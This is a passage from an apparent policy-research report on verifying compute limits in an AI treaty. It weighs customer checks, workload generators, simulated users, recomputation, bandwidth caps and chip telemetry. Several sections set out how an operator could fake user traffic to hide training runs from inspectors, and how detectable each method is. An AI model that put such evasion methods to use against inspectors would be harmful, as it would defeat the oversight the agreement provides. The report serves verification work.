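Classified customers are harder still, since the operator can't name them and the inspector can't call them. A defence ministry might use the model over its own private line or from machines in the same building, and its traffic might never reach the taps. Setting aside a small quota of chips for such work looks like a natural compromise, but the numbers are discouraging. Only 32 H100s running for a year would reach the draft treaty's limit. Any useful quota would have to be far larger, so it would need physical restrictions as well, such as the limits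 on bandwidth between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart discuss. The inspector would then be relying on the hardware and not on the customers. (An operator's own staff raise a similar problem, since the operator employs the only witnesses.)

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Laws that require cloud companies to identify their customers could give inspectors a starting list. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records, but it had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. The proposal covered customers who rent machines to run their own software, so it would probably have missed most people who only send questions to a ready-made model. China's cybersecurity law already requires many online services to register users under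 their real names, but the Chinese state can control those records, and its claim might be the one an inspector is testing.

Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said it would verify some new accounts through Persona, an outside firm that asks for a government identity document and a live selfie. An outside verifier would be useful to an inspector because it has its own log and could report how many different people had passed the check, and when, without naming them. Before relying on that number, the inspector would have to check, as an auditor does with intermediaries, whether the operator's contract with the verifier lets the operator interfere. A passed check also proves only that somebody opened an account, so the inspector would still need evidence of use.

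Identity records would help inspectors contact customers independently. They can't replace that contact, because the operator or its contractor collects them.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Operators will object that their customer lists are trade secrets and that their customers never agreed to hear from a foreign inspector. Both objections are reasonable, even though Javice used the privacy argument to cover a fraud. JPMorgan's mistake was to protect privacy by removing the contact details from the file. It could have kept them in and let a neutral party contact the customers.

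For an AI agreement, that neutral party might be an international body acceptable to both sides. It would choose the sample, learn the names of only the customers in it, contact them and give the inspector a result such as "29 of 30 confirmed, one did not reply". Even a sample of 299 would reveal fewer than one in a thousand of a service's 300,000 customers. The operator could also tell new customers in its terms of service that they might get such a letter. In some countries this would give it a legal basis for sharing their details, and it might raise the reply rate.

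This arrangement protects small customers better than large ones, because a sample weighted by usage will nearly always include the biggest clients, whose names a competitor would most like to know. The operator has to trust the neutral party with those names, as a company trusts its auditors, but a leak to a rival state would be harder to punish than a leak by an accounting firm.

Some customers also have good reason to fear being contacted. A dissident or a journalist may not want any official body to know that they use a foreign AI service, and the inspector can't offer much protection if the customer's government is a party to the agreement. These customers should be free to refuse without the refusal counting against the operator. An operator with many of them would then have a low reply rate even though its customers are real, and the inspector would need a larger sample or payment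 records to compensate.

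## How convincingly can user traffic be simulated?

An operator that invents customers also has to invent their requests, because inspectors can compare the customer list with the traffic. Engineers routinely test servers with workload generators, programs that imitate user requests, before they buy chips or change software. Published evaluations of these programs are the best evidence of how closely software can imitate a genuine service's traffic. Evidence of how well imitations hold up against someone trying to detect them has to come from other fields, mainly internet censorship, advertising fraud and research on simulated users.

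### What an imitation costs in chips

The easiest way to simulate user traffic is to send data of the right size at the right times without using the declared model to generate it. The data might be random bytes, passages from a library or the output of a much smaller model. This filler passes any test that measures only volume and timing, but it fails recomputation. If half of the logged answers are filler, rerunning ten chosen at random will almost certainly expose it.

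An operator can avoid that by running the declared model on invented requests. The answers then pass because the declared model generated them, but the operator can't use the same chips for training at the same time.

Take the cluster of 10,000 chips again, and suppose it has no customers at all. The number of chips left for hidden training is roughly

free chips = chips × (1 − required share ÷ speed advantage)

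The required share is how much of the cluster the traffic must account for to satisfy the inspector. The speed advantage is the number of tokens a chip produces when imitating the service for each token it would produce running the declared model. It is 1 if the operator runs the declared model and about 2.5 for a small model, going by NVIDIA's figures for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 on the same chip. For filler, it is so large that nearly every chip stays free.

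| Imitation | Free chips if traffic must account for the whole cluster | Free chips if it must account for half | Result when inspectors rerun a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler data | nearly 10,000 | nearly 10,000 | fails |
| A small model in place of the declared one | 6,000 | 8,000 | fails |
| The declared model on invented requests | 0 | 5,000 | passes |

Once inspectors rerun samples, the operator has to run the declared model and can hide only as many chips as the inspector's margin of error covers. That margin is still about half the cluster, and 5,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit in under two and a half days. An operator whose real customers keep half its chips busy can hide just as many without simulating any users. More convincing simulated traffic doesn't help the operator hide more chips, but a better estimate of tokens per chip would help the inspector.

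Invented requests also need text. On the day covered by DeepSeek's report, customers sent about 266 billion input tokens that were not in the service's cache. Generating that much text with a model of the same size, at DeepSeek's generation speed, would occupy about 1,660 chips, nearly as many as the 1,814 that ran the whole service. Those chips could be in another building, but the draft treaty would require the operator to declare a cluster of that size too. Copying text from books or websites takes almost no computation, but a reader might notice that the prompts make no sense as requests.

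Recomputation shows which model wrote an answer but not when, so the checking facility would also have to look for repeated answers in the log.

### How good are workload generators?

Many published tests of serving software use what Xiang and colleagues call the naive method. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), and their lengths come from a public collection of conversations such as ShareGPT. The tool in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) replays recorded arrival times by default but still offers Poisson arrivals to users who want a different request rate.

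Xiang and colleagues designed their generator, ServeGen, around individual clients because a few large clients caused most of the changes they saw in Alibaba's traffic. The user chooses the number of clients and the total request rate. ServeGen then gives each client its own rate, burstiness and request lengths, taken from a pool of real clients or from the user's data. It samples each client's requests separately, preserves the shared history within conversations, and then merges the streams.

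The ServeGen paper checked its simulated traffic by comparing the request rate in each three-second window with the average request length in that window, over three-hour periods. In the real traffic the two were related, probably because a large client that suddenly sends more requests pulls the average towards its own typical length. ServeGen's traffic showed much the same relationship. The naive traffic showed almost none, and its request rate varied too little.

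The ServeGen paper also estimates how many servers it would take to handle ten minutes of real traffic, or 30,000 requests, within set response times. In one case, 24 servers were needed. Tests with ServeGen's traffic gave 25, while tests with naive traffic, the older method, gave only 12, even though the overall averages were the same.

These tests favored ServeGen because it drew on the same clients whose traffic it was copying. An operator without customers would need data on another service's customers, though Alibaba has published simplified descriptions of real clients. Xiang and colleagues could not see the content of requests, so they did not test how much prompts overlap. They also left out requests that trigger web searches or other tools, and trends that last for months.

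One of their experiments is relevant to a subtler cheat, in which an operator tries to make a small genuine service look bigger. They scaled up the multi-turn conversations from R1's traffic in two ways. Shortening the gaps between all requests made the traffic highly bursty. Adding more conversations, while keeping the pauses within each one unchanged, made the traffic steadier than the original. Someone who knows the normal pauses within conversations can therefore detect the first method, but may not detect the second.

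FineServe, the generator by Zhang and colleagues, can replay recorded requests or make new ones. To make new ones, it draws arrival times from gamma distributions fitted to five-minute stretches of the trace. For small models, which often received several requests in the same millisecond, it also models the number of arrivals per millisecond. It draws an input length and a matching output length, can adjust both for the kind of task, and takes the text from public collections. Finally, it mixes the streams for different models.

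Zhang and colleagues evaluated the generator by producing 1,000 requests for each group of models and plotting the requests per second beside a replay of real ones. They judged that the two looked alike but gave no numerical measure of the match. At the marketplace's average rate, 1,000 requests are about seven seconds of traffic, although any single group of models would take longer to receive that many. This test is too limited to show whether the simulated traffic would stay realistic over a week.

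A generator can also match every statistic separately and still produce unrealistic traffic. Lazuka, Anghel and Parnell (2024), in *LLM-Pilot*, studied 17.3 million requests from about 2,500 users of a platform inside IBM. When they sampled each feature of a request independently, a test server's throughput was on average 13 per cent lower, and its delay before the first token 30 per cent longer, than when they kept the features together. Independent sampling made the load look harder in this case, so the error can go in either direction. Only 46,500 of the 10.7 billion possible combinations of features occurred in their records. An inspector with such records could look for requests with combinations that real customers never send.

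Simulating agent traffic means reproducing further dependencies. *AgentPerfBench* (Lau, Cao and colleagues, 2026) fills its artificial requests with random tokens, because a server's speed depends on the length of a text and hardly at all on its content. For coding agents, response times late in long sessions were off by 31.1 per cent when each artificial session started with its own text, but by only 3.2 per cent when all sessions began with the same 1,024 tokens, which the server could store once and reuse. Arya and colleagues built a traffic generator for Microsoft's research agent. It reproduced how well a memory-saving method worked, but a version without the links between session length, context and pauses did not. They claim to match only shapes and proportions, not the size of the fleet.

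All these evaluations judge a generator by the load it puts on a server, which is what engineers need, but an inspector needs to know whether a sceptic could tell the artificial trace from a real one. Random tokens would fail as soon as anyone read a prompt. A sceptic with good reference data might also detect artificial timing. Arya and colleagues report that their artificial distributions of session length, pauses and cache use differ from the real ones by at most 0.10 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A standard test would usually detect a gap of 0.10 with about 400 real and 400 artificial sessions, and the research agent had 9,486 sessions in its busiest hour.

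That calculation assumes the sceptic knows what the genuine distribution should be. Zhang and colleagues used the same statistic to compare each five minutes of real marketplace traffic with the next five, and often found large differences for small models. A genuine service can fail this test when compared with its own recent traffic, so an inspector who applied it strictly would accuse honest operators.

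### What happens when someone looks for the fake

Censors have a lot of practice at spotting imitated traffic. Several governments block Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, so developers have disguised its traffic as something more ordinary. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) examined three such disguises. SkypeMorph imitated a Skype video call, CensorSpoofer another kind of internet call, and StegoTorus either Skype or ordinary web browsing. All three failed, and a censor who controlled just one Wi-Fi access point could recognise a single session.

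SkypeMorph and StegoTorus carefully copied the sizes of Skype's packets but omitted the separate control connection that accompanies every genuine call. Adding a fake control connection wouldn't have solved the problem, because in a real call the two connections react to each other. Error responses are even harder to copy, because each program handles malformed requests in its own way and an imitation has to match one particular program on every possible error. Small details can be enough for a censor to identify traffic. In 2011, Iran blocked all Tor traffic for several weeks after its censors noticed unusual numbers in the way Tor set up encryption.

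Houmansadr and colleagues conclude that an imitator has to get everything right, because a censor needs only a few discrepancies to detect the imitation. They recommend running the genuine program and hiding the message inside its encrypted content. Kadianakis (2013) came to a similar view in a message to a Tor mailing list, *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, and suggested building disguises out of a real browser and a real web server. Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, draws the same lesson for new designs in its summary of the paper by Houmansadr and colleagues.

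For an AI service, running the genuine program means running the declared model, which takes up the chips. The rest of the analogy is less favourable to the inspector. A few discrepancies are enough to expose an imitation only when the genuine traffic is consistent, as it was with Skype, where every real call had a control connection. Real AI services differ widely in burstiness, daily cycle and request length, and they change within weeks. But some relationships hold on any service with human users. When answers slow down, for instance, people should cancel more requests, resend more of them and complain more. An inspector would do better to check these relationships than any single distribution.

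### Fake viewers on a large scale

Advertising fraud is closer to the inspector's problem, because the fraudsters had to imitate people for years. Advertisers pay websites when people view their ads, so criminals set up fake websites and use software to view the ads. In November 2018 the US Department of Justice announced charges against eight people over two of these schemes, Methbot and 3ve.

According to the prosecutors, Methbot ran from September 2014 to December 2016 on more than 1,900 rented servers. The software moved a fake mouse, scrolled down pages, stopped videos partway through and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. Its operators leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and registered them so that the servers looked like home computers. Advertisers paid over $7 million for views that no person had made. 3ve ran from December 2015 to October 2018 and was harder to spot, because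 its browsers were hidden on 1.7 million infected computers whose addresses actually belonged to homes and businesses. It cost advertisers over $29 million.

White Ops, a company that detects automated traffic, exposed Methbot in December 2016 after examining the programs that loaded the advertisements. These programs only pretended to be ordinary browsers. As in the Tor cases, the investigators succeeded by looking at how the software behaved. The addresses and mouse movements did not expose Methbot. White Ops and Google later investigated 3ve with other companies and the FBI.

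White Ops estimated that Methbot earned $3 million to $5 million a day, which is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' total of $7 million. The prosecutors may have counted only what they could prove, but the gap suggests that even people who have found fake traffic can struggle to measure it.

Both schemes lasted more than two years even though their victims were losing money. An operator that invents users for its own service takes nothing from anybody, so no outsider has a financial reason to investigate. It might also need to keep up the deception for only a few days while the hidden training run finishes. But answers from the declared model are more expensive to produce than fake views, which cost almost nothing. The fraudsters could not have run Methbot on 1,900 servers if every view had needed an expensive chip.

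### Do simulated users read like people?

If inspectors can read sampled requests, the invented ones must also read as if customers wrote them. Researchers already simulate users to test chatbots cheaply, by asking a language model to play a person. The obvious faults are easy to correct. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of chatbots that talk about mental health, the first simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their feelings between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. After the researchers added style instructions, the messages got shorter, and many simulated users left the conversation in apparent frustration.

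Simulated users still differ from real ones in subtler ways. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work finding that models trained to follow instructions are too predictable, cooperative and well organised to stand in for people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also reports consistent differences between people and simulated users given almost identical tasks.

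The most useful experiment for an inspector is Google's *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), in which 897 people were paid to shop for clothes by talking to a chatbot, producing 4,146 conversations. In about a fifth of the tasks, participants unknowingly got a chatbot designed to be confusing and unhelpful. The researchers compared the real users with three kinds of simulated user: one given only instructions, one given similar real conversations as examples, and one trained on the real conversations. None fully matched the real users, but the two that had seen real data reacted more realistically to the bad chatbot.

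Meshi and colleagues also found that language models without special training were often poor at telling human conversations from simulated ones, so they had to train a classifier on both kinds. An inspector doing the same would need genuine conversations, and the natural source of those is the operator under suspicion. Paying volunteers to use the service, as Google did, would avoid relying on the operator.

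People are also unreliable judges. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants were worse at telling human group discussions from fake ones when Llama 3 70B generated the fakes than when GPT-4o did. Longer conversations seemed easier to identify. Both models are now more than two years old, so text from current models is probably harder to detect.

An inspector can still detect simulated traffic with a classifier that is often wrong about single conversations. Suppose it is right only 60 per cent of the time, for human and simulated conversations alike. It would flag 40 per cent of the conversations on a wholly genuine service, and 50 per cent if half of them were simulated. About 150 conversations would be enough to distinguish the two, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection. The test's main weakness is that the 40 per cent false-positive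 rate has to be right for the particular service.

Sounding human also matters less on the many services where software writes most of the requests, such as Microsoft's research agent. A program that sends the same template thousands of times is normal on such a service, but a classifier for human writing would flag all of its requests. The classifier can still help detect fake users if the operator declares a consumer chatbot. If the operator declares a service for software developers, the inspector has to find out what job the software was doing and for whom.

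### Matching everything for months

To pass all the tests described so far, an operator would have to invent traffic that accounts for enough chips, follows the declared customers' waking hours and reads like their work. The operator would also have to produce payments, matching records on the customers' side and a visible presence in other companies' data on app use, and keep all of it consistent for as long as the inspection lasted.

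Unplanned events make traffic harder to simulate. Zhang and colleagues note that a new model or a sudden change in availability can quickly redirect demand on their marketplace. A rival's launch should draw some customers away from a genuine service, and a rival's outage should bring some in. Public holidays also change traffic, since office workers stop sending requests and people at home may send more. ServeGen and FineServe fit their settings to past traffic, so they can't predict how customers would react to an event that hasn't happened. A cheating operator would have to guess the size of each reaction, then adjust the traffic, payments and complaints to match.

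The inspector also has to guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year brings 24 informative events and that a fake service has a 5 per cent chance of looking odd at each one. It would have a 29 per cent chance of getting through the year without looking odd. If a genuine service has a 2 per cent chance of looking odd at each event, 38 per cent of genuine services would look odd at least once. An inspector who waited for a second odd event would suspect only 8 per cent of genuine services but would catch only 34 per cent of fakes.

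An inspector could also cause events, as Houmansadr and colleagues did when they sent errors to the disguised programs. This is an inference from their work and from ConvApparel, and nobody seems to have tried it on an AI service. Under an agreement, the inspector could choose, at short notice, a ten-minute period in which the operator would start answers a few seconds late. Real users would abandon some requests and repeat others. The effect might be small. In Google's experiment, the bad chatbot made people more frustrated (0.16 on average, against 0.06), but the 10.8 per cent drop in accepted recommendations was not statistically significant. The inspector would need many users and would have to run the same test on services known to be genuine.

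A state has large advantages in simulating user traffic. It controls the domestic networks, banks and records, so it can keep them consistent. It can also order public bodies to use the service, and it knows its own holidays and can schedule domestic outages. Generating the traffic takes very few people. Prosecutors said the eight people charged over Methbot and 3ve had produced billions of fake views. The model that generates the requests can also be small, and the one behind LLM-Pilot takes up less than a megabyte.

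The argument against the state's success is that simulating users takes many people, any of whom could expose the scheme. Payments need bank staff, invented companies need directors, and a customer that the inspector may visit needs employees who can describe their work. If each participant had a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the scheme in a given year, independently of the others, the yearly risk of exposure would be under 1 per cent with eight participants and 63 per cent with 1,000. Nobody has measured the true rate, which is probably lower for vetted officials and higher for employees of ordinary companies. Participants may also not know that they are part of a deception, like the data scientist whom Frank's founder misled.

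Checks that force an operator to involve more people in faking traffic are therefore more useful than further statistics on timing, which a few engineers can learn to match. The most useful checks involve people abroad, whom the state can't instruct. A state can avoid those checks by claiming to serve only its own citizens, which leaves the inspector with little beyond the taps and recomputation.

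## What can a cluster with real customers still hide?

An operator with real customers doesn't need to simulate any. Its requests and revenue are real, and any customer the inspector writes to can truthfully confirm having used the service. The inspector still has to work out how much of the cluster those customers use. Counting tokens gives an estimate only to within about a factor of two, and it can't show what the remaining chips are doing.

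Those chips matter because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets low limits of 10^24 FLOP for training a new model and 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing one. At the speed they assume for an H100, reaching the first takes about 11,700 chip-days and the second about 1,170. The table applies these figures to a cluster of 10,000 chips and assumes the free chips lose no time.

| Share of the cluster serving customers | Free chips | Time to reach the limit for a new model | Time to reach the limit for an existing model |
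|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1,000 | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 82 per cent (DeepSeek's average as a share of its peak) | 1,840 | 6 days | 15 hours |
| 50 per cent | 5,000 | 2.3 days | 6 hours |
| 20 per cent | 8,000 | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |

### Chips that serve by day and train at night

The second row describes ordinary business. In its post about a day's traffic, DeepSeek says it runs its models on all available nodes when demand is high and moves some nodes to research and training when demand falls at night. Its peak use exceeded its average by about 51 nodes, so on average 410 chips were free over the day. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 410 chips would reach the limit for a new model in about four weeks. A fairly small service, with about 2,200 chips at its peak, could therefore do that much training every month without turning away any customers.

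The free share depends on how strongly demand rises and falls. If demand follows the wave used earlier, 1 + a × cos(2πt/24), and the operator has just enough chips for the peak, then

free share = 1 − average demand ÷ peak demand = a ÷ (1 + a)

A swing of 23 per cent either side of the average frees about 19 per cent of the chips, close to DeepSeek's figure, and a swing of 50 per cent frees a third. So the daily cycle, which helps to show that the customers are human, also frees chips for other work. A service with customers around the world has a flatter cycle and fewer free chips, but its traffic is harder to distinguish from automated traffic.

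A training run can stop and restart, because engineers routinely save half-finished weights and continue from them later. The inspector should therefore compare tokens with chips hour by hour, since a daily total could hide a night with no user traffic. The operator could also declare which groups of chips change jobs and when. The inspector would then use the traffic test during serving hours and ask for logs and code for the rest. If the operator wants to keep inspectors away from its research, it can assign separate chips to each job, but then nearly a fifth of the serving chips would be idle on average.

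Operators also keep spare chips in case of hardware faults, growth or sudden demand after a launch. The draft treaty would require them to switch these chips off when other checks are too weak. An honest operator would then respond more slowly to a surge, because the chips have to load the model again before they can answer requests.

At night, an operator can fill its idle chips with training or with customers' batch jobs. The inspector can count the batch jobs in the uplink traffic.

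### Staff and their agents

A company that builds models is usually among their heaviest users. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic also estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company rated itself, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI.

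An inspector would want to know how many chips 30,000 agents need. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about one per agent every 80 seconds. Suppose each decision was one model call of the median size that Zhu and colleagues recorded for coding agents, with 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. At DeepSeek's speeds, a billion such calls would keep only about 120 chips busy for the month. If every agent instead wrote 50 tokens a second without pausing, together they would write 1.5 million tokens a second, which would need about 1,400 chips. Anthropic's models may need several times as many chips per token as DeepSeek's did, and the company has other platforms, so neither figure is an estimate of its real use.

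The inspector can use the same arithmetic to check an operator's explanation. If an operator says that 5,000 chips serve its own staff's agents, then at DeepSeek's speeds that implies about 107,000 agents writing continuously. The operator should be able to show who started them and what they produced.

The agents' tokens are only part of internal use, though, because research agents also launch experiments that run on chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, cite work by Denain and Wu showing that a significant amount of chip use goes to experiments rather than final training runs, and warn that such experiments may not look like either a normal training run or a normal customer service. Anthropic's published breakdown of its computing doesn't help much here. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing for AI research and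 development went to safety work, but that figure leaves out customer use.

A cluster that serves only customers may be unusual, and an honest operator is more likely to declare a mixture. The inspector then has to test a claimed split, for example 60 per cent customers, 15 per cent staff and 25 per cent research. The uplink gives direct evidence only of the customer share. It may give some evidence of the staff share if staff requests also come in from outside, but agents running inside the building leave little trace on it.

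The draft treaty would allow Anthropic's 30,000 agents because they run an existing model, but they might also help to produce a better one sooner, through experiments that each stay below the training limits. Scher and Thiergart chose to verify large training runs partly because run size is sometimes a proxy for risk, and they say that future agreements may need to cover inference or later stages of training. A traffic test would be much less useful under such an agreement, since it can only show that the chips are running a model for somebody.

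### Training that is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training and inference. A finished or nearly finished model attempts many problems, such as math or coding tasks. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The cycle then repeats with the new weights. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, and only the weight adjustment is training in the sense used so far. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe this as a large amount of inference with a small amount of traditional training.

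Two published ratios give a rough idea of how chip time divides between writing attempts and training on them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) says that chips typically read prompt tokens 3 to 10 times as fast as they write answer tokens. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that working out how to change the weights takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards, so training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. If reading a token takes one unit of chip time, writing one takes 3 to 10 units and training on one takes about 3. Writing the attempts would therefore take 50 to 77 per cent of the chip time, or 80 to 93 per cent if the trainer discarded three attempts in four and learned only from the rest.

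An operator could then truthfully say that its chips spend most of their time on inference while they train a model. The model's attempts at training tasks don't have to leave the building, so a traffic test can't distinguish them from idle chips or internal use. The inspector has to find out whether anyone uses the outputs to change the weights.

The agreement also has to define which operations count. The draft treaty sets its limits in FLOP, and chips do fewer operations per second when generating text than when processing input or training. On the same assumptions, and if the trainer used every attempt, a cluster doing reinforcement learning would need roughly 1.5 to 3 times as long as the table shows to do the same number of operations. If the agreement counted only the weight updates, it would miss about a quarter of the operations, or more if the trainer discarded some attempts. An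 inspector working from chip-hours would have trouble separating the generation of attempts from the weight updates without logs.

### Rerunning a sample of the answers

Several measurements that address different parts of the problem can supplement the traffic test. Recomputation, which means rerunning sampled requests on the declared model, checks the part of the cluster that customers use.

Rerunning a request doesn't always give the same answer, even when the operator is honest. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers. If the server records the seed, which determines those random numbers, a rerun should pick the same tokens. But chips' rounding errors depend on the order in which they add numbers, and that order changes with how many other customers they are serving. Occasionally the difference in rounding changes which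 token the server picks. Rinberg and colleagues demonstrated this by sending one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 20,000 times with the same seed. The completions agreed at most positions and diverged at a few.

Their method therefore allows for ordinary rounding errors instead of requiring an exact match. It estimates how likely the declared model would be to choose each logged token with the recorded seed, and treats tokens that are too unlikely as suspicious. The checker already has the whole answer, so the model can read it like a prompt, which is much faster than generating it again.

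Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, built this method to catch thieves who steal a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. They tested models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent, so that stealing the model would take over 200 times as long. The false-positive rate is unclear because it is given as below 10^-2 (1 per cent) in the abstract but as 10^-2 per cent, a hundred times lower, in the list of contributions.

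If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest answer of 410 tokens, the average on Chutes, would contain about four suspicious tokens at the higher rate. At the lower rate, only about one honest answer in 25 would contain any. In either case, an inspector shouldn't treat one suspicious token as proof. It would be better to measure the normal rate on a supervised run of the same software and look for answers that exceed it.

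Rerunning a useful sample takes little compute. At the average request size on Chutes, the 3,200 checks in the earlier example would cover about 20 million tokens. DeepSeek's figures imply that a chip can read about 4,000 tokens a second if none come from the cache, so the checks would take about an hour and a half of one chip's time. The checking facility would still need more than one chip, because a large model needs many chips at once just to run.

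Reruns can confirm that the declared model wrote the answers. For a traffic test, this mainly helps the inspector estimate more accurately how many chips a given number of tokens requires. Reruns can also test a claim of long hidden reasoning if the logs include the reasoning tokens.

Reruns might also help detect reinforcement learning, although Rinberg and colleagues don't test this. The trainer changes the weights after every cycle, so later attempts should match the declared weights less and less well. But the inspector would need to see the attempts, and a tap on the building's uplink doesn't record data that stays inside. Like the hash checks, reruns also miss any other job that sends nothing out, such as training on chips that serve no customers.

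### Limits on internal traffic

An inspector can target those chips with a bandwidth limit, which slows the links between groups of chips. Customers' text still gets through, but a training run spread over many groups can't share its results fast enough. Scher and Thiergart gave the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. They expected that such a limit would need only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would need physical access to the cluster but no access to its code.

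Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in July 2026. Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty, supervised the project. They used two servers connected by an ordinary 100 Gb/s network, each with two A100s (an older Nvidia chip). A program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds, and they compared five-minute averages. For training, they ran Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps across all four chips, then a mixture-of-experts model. For inference, they served text, image and video models.

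In the main comparison, training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes per second sent by text inference. Other training runs reached 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Among the inference jobs, image generation sent the most, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second with one request every two seconds. Video generation sent less because the chips spent longer computing each clip. Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which all the inference jobs stayed under once they were running. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception or a supervised way of loading models.

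The prototype is a long way from a production cluster. Its models were small enough to fit on one or two chips, while a large service may split one model across dozens. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests left out caching, reinforcement learning, and methods that train only a small part of the weights and therefore exchange much less data. The monitor was also software on the operator's own machines, so an inspector would have to trust the operator's readings.

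Their estimate for a large model shows why the limit might have to rise. For DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, they calculate that a training run taking a step every ten seconds would have to move about 260 gigabytes per second in and out of each server group. A group of 72 chips doing inference would need about 1.4 megabytes per second, assuming 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token. This is already above the limit they propose for the prototype. If each token also carried 250 bytes of streaming packaging, as in Cankaya's example, the group would need about 180 megabytes per second. Training would then need only about 1,400 times as much bandwidth as inference, instead of about 190,000 times. Adding the packaging outside the limited links would avoid most of this narrowing.

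A ratio of 1,400 would still leave plenty of room for a limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a reasonable limit would slow training by perhaps 100 times. In the example of a half-used cluster, the 5,000 free chips would then need about 230 days to reach the limit for a new model, instead of 2.3 days. The inspector could then accept a traffic test that is wrong by a factor of two, because the chips it missed could no longer work together on one large run.

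The company Lucid Computing proposes a more elaborate version in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Each group of chips, or "pod", is just big enough to serve the largest permitted model, for instance one rack of 72 chips. A device limits the traffic in and out of each pod, and a router sends every request to a randomly chosen pod. Lucid gives a larger estimate, that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long, as it would without the restrictions.

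Nobody has tested this figure. Lucid, which hopes to build the system, says it has not yet implemented the design or had anyone try to break it. A language model wrote the appendix containing the calculations, using a research tool based on Anthropic's Claude. The appendix's summary gives only a factor of 100 or more. The result also depends heavily on the chosen limit of 1 Gb/s per pod. A limit of 10 Gb/s would reduce the factor from 350 to 35.

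The estimate covers only models that are too big for one pod, which is a serious gap for the draft treaty. Lucid's appendix assumes that a rack of 72 GB200s can sustain 2.88 × 10^17 FLOP per second in training. At that rate, one rack would do 10^23 FLOP in four days and 10^24 in 40, without sending anything over the limited links. A model the size of DeepSeek's would fit in the rack's 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, since it would take up about 5.4 terabytes at the eight bytes per parameter that the appendix assumes for training. Lucid states that training within one pod, including reinforcement learning, is outside its claims, and that checking for it would need recomputation as a second stage. Bandwidth limits therefore work better for an agreement that bans models much larger than today's than for one with a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP.

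Bandwidth limits do restrict reinforcement learning spread over several pods, because each pod needs the new weights before it can generate the next round of attempts. Sending 671 gigabytes of weights takes nearly eight days at 1 megabyte per second and about an hour and a half at Lucid's limit.

Lucid's design would strengthen the traffic test because each pod may only receive requests and return answers. Any program that searches the web or runs code has to sit outside the pod, so an agent's calls to the model would cross the pod's edge even if the agent ran in the same building. The inspector could count these calls there, and the operator could no longer blame missing traffic on agents inside the building.

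Random routing might use more compute than honest operators would accept. It sends a coding agent's next request to a pod that probably hasn't stored the earlier part of the session. At DeepSeek's speeds, the median call recorded by Zhu and colleagues takes about 0.3 chip-seconds if the stored part requires no compute, but would take about 30 if a pod had to read all 120,000 tokens again. Lucid acknowledges in its brief that random routing will probably affect performance and calls for more research on how much. It also concedes that recomputation, if done correctly, gives stronger guarantees, but argues that bandwidth limits would be quicker to deploy and would not require anyone to trust an outside facility with weights or customers' data.

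### Readings from the chips

A chip's sensors can give evidence about what it is doing. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and the flow of data to and from the chip. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were jobs such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier to tell training from everything else.

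The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time on runs that were not used to build it. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. At those rates, it would flag about 306 chips at any moment in a cluster of 10,000 that only serve customers. If 5,000 of the chips were training, it would flag about 5,100, too many to attribute to error. If 500 were training, it would flag about 785. An honest service whose software was misclassified 8 per cent of the time would produce roughly the same number, so the inspector would need to know the error rate for that service.

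Unlike a traffic test, the classifier uses readings from individual chips. If the uplink traffic accounts for half of the cluster, the classifier can indicate which chips make up the other half and whether they are idle, serving the operator's staff or training. It doesn't need access to the model, the data or the code. But it does need readings that the operator can't alter, which Rahman and Tajdari say would require protected hardware and a secured channel to the inspector. Their training data has no category for reinforcement learning, so a chip that is generating attempts for it may well be classified as running inference.

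### Training in the power supply

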